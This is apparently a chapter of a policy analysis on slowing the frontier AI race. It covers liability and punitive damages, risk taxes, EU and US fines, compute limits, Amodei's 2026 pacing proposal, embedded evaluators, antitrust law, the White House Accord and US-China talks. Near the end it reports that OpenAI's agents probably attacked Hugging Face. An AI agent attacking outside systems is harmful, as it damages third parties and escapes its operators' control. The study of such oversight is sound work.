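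Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of a large disaster when a small accident happens. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $1 billion, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a much smaller accident through the same fault. If the court added $100 billion in punitive damages for the small accident, the developer's expected punitive damages would be 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

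Punitive damages for a smaller accident give the developer the right incentive before a catastrophe, but only if such an accident is likely to come first and a court can estimate the probability of each. American courts would also have trouble upholding the award, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual loss. If the small accident did $50 million of damage, an award of $100 billion would be 2,000 times the loss.

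Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. A company without enough money to pay for a disaster would pay a premium every year, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect its safety work and charge more if the work was poor. Reactor operators in the United States already have to do something similar. If any reactor has a serious accident, they all contribute to a common pool, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how they began to police one another after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. But the total cover for one nuclear accident is only about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability near that level. Private insurers are unlikely to offer much more for AI, because they have no long record of AI accidents from which to calculate a premium.

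A tax on risk can work before any accident happens, and even if the developer couldn't pay for the damage an accident would cause. If a regulator thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, it charges the developer the expected loss, $1 billion a year. The developer can lower its tax by making the model safer. But the risk is hard to estimate. If the estimate were ten times too low or too high, the tax would be $100 million or $10 billion, and developers would have a strong financial reason to dispute it. The regulator could instead tax computing power, which is easy to measure, but then a developer would pay the same for a dangerous model as for a harmless one of equal size.

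Even an accurate risk tax can be too low to stop a race. Suppose a company gains $5 billion by overtaking its rival, the rival loses $5 billion, and rushing adds $2 billion of expected harm to outsiders. The two companies together gain nothing and the public is worse off, but the company that pulls ahead still gains $3 billion after paying a $2 billion tax. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes companies' disregard for harm to others from their competition for the prize, and a tax equal to the harm corrects only the disregard.

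### What a fine costs in days of revenue

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, even if nobody has been hurt. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with steady sales, 3 per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue.

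Whether the expected fine deters a company depends on how much the company would gain by skipping the tests. Suppose that skipping them would put it in first place for seven weeks, the median time that a top-ranked model kept its position, and that it keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. The table shows how much revenue would have to rise during those seven weeks to cover the expected fine.

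| Chance of receiving the maximum fine | Rise in revenue that covers the fine |
|---|---|
| Certain | 45% |
| 1 in 2 | 22% |
| 1 in 4 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 4.5% |

A company certain to receive the maximum fine would probably wait. If it thought the chance of that fine was one in ten, a small advantage would be enough to make rushing worthwhile.

The fine is even weaker for a fast-growing company, because it depends on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its revenue for that year was lower. Its maximum fine in 2026 would be under $270 million, little more than a day's revenue at the October run rate of $81 billion. The Commission also has a stronger power: it can order a model off the European market. But it has reason to hesitate, because European businesses that rely on the model would suffer too.

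American states impose much smaller penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about six and a half minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. These laws may still influence developers through publicity and lawsuits, but the fines alone give them almost no reason to delay a profitable model.

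### Rules that bind every developer

A government can also make safety cheaper by paying for safety work directly. This avoids the problem in the model by Jensen and colleagues, where subsidized computing power can make disasters more likely. But a company that already planned to spend $100 million on safety can accept a $50 million grant and shift $50 million of its own money to capabilities. A government gets more safety work for its money if it pays half of any safety spending above last year's level, provided it can tell safety work from capability work relabeled as safety.

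A rule that binds every company works differently because it also changes what rivals do. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a law that made both companies wait would raise each company's earnings from 2 to 3, which may be why some companies ask for such a rule.

In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Dario Amodei replied in an essay that the government should make testing compulsory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the risks he wanted tests to cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. Amodei published the essay with a legislative proposal from Anthropic and promised substantial money to support it.

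Testing rules need someone to check that developers follow them. Illinois SB 315 adds outside audits, which are more useful than a company's own report. But if the company writes its own safety framework, an auditor can confirm that it kept its promises without assessing whether those promises were adequate.

A common rule is less effective when some rivals don't have to obey it. How much less depends on how far behind those rivals are and on what the rule delays. Suppose an unregulated developer is four months behind, about the gap between open and closed models. If the rule delays each release by two months for tests but lets work on the next model continue, the regulated companies stay two months ahead. If the rule also stops development during the tests, the delay grows by two months with each model, so the unregulated developer draws level at the second model and leads from the third.

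The European and Californian laws limit this leak by covering foreign companies that sell in those markets. They cannot control what a foreign developer trains for use in its own country, and once someone has published an open model, anyone can download it. The US government may also widen the differences between states' rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation.

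Critics object that strict rules help the companies that already dominate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply and that start-ups would never get going. This is a real danger when compliance costs are fixed. Anthropic could easily afford a compliance team that costs $50 million a year, but a company with $30 million in sales could not. Lawmakers can avoid most of the problem by exempting small companies, as California did when it limited SB 53's main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it has many customers, and a revenue-based exemption would miss it.

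### Fewer rivals, smaller prizes and less computing power

A government could also try to make the contest less intense by letting leading developers merge or by putting frontier development into a single public project. The single-race models give conflicting results on whether going from five rivals to two would help, but in all of them having no rival is safer than having one. However, one project with no competitor would give whoever ran it enormous power, and outsiders would have no other project's safety record to compare with its own. Most people would probably not accept those drawbacks in return for slower development.

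Sharing the prize could weaken the incentive to take risks without reducing the number of companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers promise in advance to give away a share of any extraordinary profits from AI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take a 25 per cent risk of disaster when µ is 1.5 and losing is as bad as a disaster. If sharing made losing only three quarters as bad as a disaster, they would take no risk. But a promise to share money does little to change the incentives of a company that wants to win because it distrusts its rival's judgement or values.

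Limits on computing power are the most practical way to slow all AI developers at once. Large training runs need specialized chips that few companies can make, and data centres that are hard to hide. An inspector can count chips much more easily than judge whether a company is being careful. But a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. If they become 1.5 to 3 times as efficient each year, developers under an unchanged limit would have 2.25 to 9 times as much effective compute after two years. Some person or agency would have to keep lowering the limit, and would therefore control who could build advanced AI.

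American policy in 2026 favoured expanding AI over restraining it. In November Trump promised to keep pushing for data centres in the United States, despite opposition from voters in both parties, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. His government restricts computing power in China, but it does so to preserve an American lead.

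### The proposals of 2026

The year's main proposals for slowing AI development came from the companies and their employees. The table shows how far these proposals and the governments' own initiatives had progressed by early December.

| Date | Proposal | Legally enforceable? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter | No | No international system for slowing down |
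| 12 September | Amodei: outside evaluators within companies | No | Under way at Anthropic; OpenAI has promised the same |
| 12 September | Amodei: joint limits among companies in democracies | Only with a new law or a lawful contract | Lawmakers doubt the antitrust waiver |
| 12 September | Amodei: a global agreement | Only by treaty | No treaty |
| 25 September | US-China dialogue | No | Leaders met in November and announced unspecified "guardrails" |
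| 29 September | White House Accord | No | First deadline is 31 December |

The letter asked for tools rather than an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among those who signed it. Axios reports that they acknowledged no company could risk slowing down alone and wanted Washington to support an international framework that could slow everyone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The companies' involvement makes the letter weaker evidence of an employee revolt and stronger evidence that the companies see themselves in a stag hunt.

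Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed starting with a step each developer can take alone, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, and eventually other governments, including China's, would join a system with inspections. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of such a limit. If a model's success rate at breaking into computer systems on its own exceeded a certain level, the model would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could train it further or release it.

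Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. As far as is publicly known, Musk and Hassabis did not make the same promise. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down.

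A better objection than Trump's, which was the rivalry with China, is that a slower pace postpones whatever good AI would do. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine. A six-month delay would then lead to 500,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing all 8 billion of them by more than about 1 in 16,000. Someone who thinks the danger is serious will readily accept that trade, provided the six months make AI safer. If companies use the time to stockpile chips and then go twice as fast, patients will have waited without any gain in safety. Amodei's plan would also lose fewer benefits than a general halt, because hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models.

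### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that needs no agreement between rivals. They could let rivals learn sooner about unreleased models and tell the public about accidents a company would rather keep quiet.

Amodei compared the evaluators Anthropic invites to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objects to the comparison, pointing out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Anthropic's invited evaluators can complain, publish or leave, but they cannot stop a training run.

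Who pays the evaluators also matters. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That $200 million a year is less than one day's revenue for Anthropic, but the Accenture team that does the work has a reason to want to keep the contract. The magazine also questions the independence of METR, which takes no money from AI companies, citing personal and funding ties between its donors and Anthropic's leaders. The magazine is hostile to Amodei's whole plan, but an evaluator does need to be independent of donors as well as clients.

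An experiment in another industry shows how much payment can matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of factories as over the legal limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution.

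AI evaluators have a harder job than people who measure smoke because they have no agreed instrument. If anything, this gives an evaluator who is friendly with the developer more room to be lenient. A law requiring all frontier developers to pay into one fund, with a public body assigning the evaluators, would remove much of the temptation to be lenient at little cost.

### What competition law forbids

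Companies that try to agree on a slower pace are subject to the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal without considering whether they did any good. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that breaks the law can owe its victims three times their losses, and executives can go to prison.

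An agreement between AI companies to train smaller models or delay releases looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, and it may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not argue that competition itself was unsafe.

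According to Holland & Knight, companies that promise to invest together in safety research, while each decides its own timetable, are in a much better position under antitrust law than companies that promise to slow down together. A federal law on joint research partially protects such research projects. Amodei recognized the antitrust difficulty and asked for coordination "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

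PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worried the waiver would strengthen the biggest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to release models less often also face less pressure to cut prices. If a joint delay let four companies keep prices 10 per cent higher on $200 billion of yearly sales, their customers would pay an extra $20 billion a year.

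Most of the competition experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too. One said that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. But many thought the authorities should explain in advance what they would allow. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned agreement. This seems a better first step than a waiver, since the department can approve one specific plan and reconsider it later. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, however, so customers could still sue a company that has a favourable one.

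Companies can also slow down without an agreement among themselves. They may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them, since American law protects joint lobbying. Each may also announce its own limits and watch whether others do the same, which is how the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain each other. Courts generally allow companies to copy a rival's public conduct unless they secretly agreed to do so. Embedded evaluators would make copying easier, but they would have to be careful about passing one developer's plans to another, because exchanging plans can itself be evidence of a conspiracy.

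### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text allows for these promises to become law later.

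The accord has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor that suits it. The promises cover checking and don't limit speed, so a company could keep all of them and still develop AI as fast as before.

By 3 December the companies had agreed to hire the outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA's report of the same title (2026) adds that they would only "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January.

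Breaking a public promise can have legal consequences even without a penalty clause. American regulators can act against companies that deceive their customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that announced an audit and never held one would be taking a legal risk, though one that held a lenient audit would probably be safe. Trump has created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, whose report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the beginning of February. The officials could recommend stronger measures, although Trump has described the present approach as self-policing.

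### The dialogue between the United States and China

Rules that bind only American companies don't constrain China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Its aims include sharing good methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

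Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details. This was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. But in the same week he told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle AI.

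The most specific result concerns weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding, so the two governments could later disagree about what it covers.

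The United States also tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, with new limits on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the controls could strain already fragile relations.

A channel for reporting accidents would be useful even if both countries kept racing. In July OpenAI took several days to realize that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken the attack for an act of war, and a prompt explanation could have prevented retaliation. But neither side would learn from the channel how fast the other was developing AI. A joint limit on speed would require each government to check the other's largest training runs, probably by sending inspectors to its data centres. Neither has announced any such arrangement.
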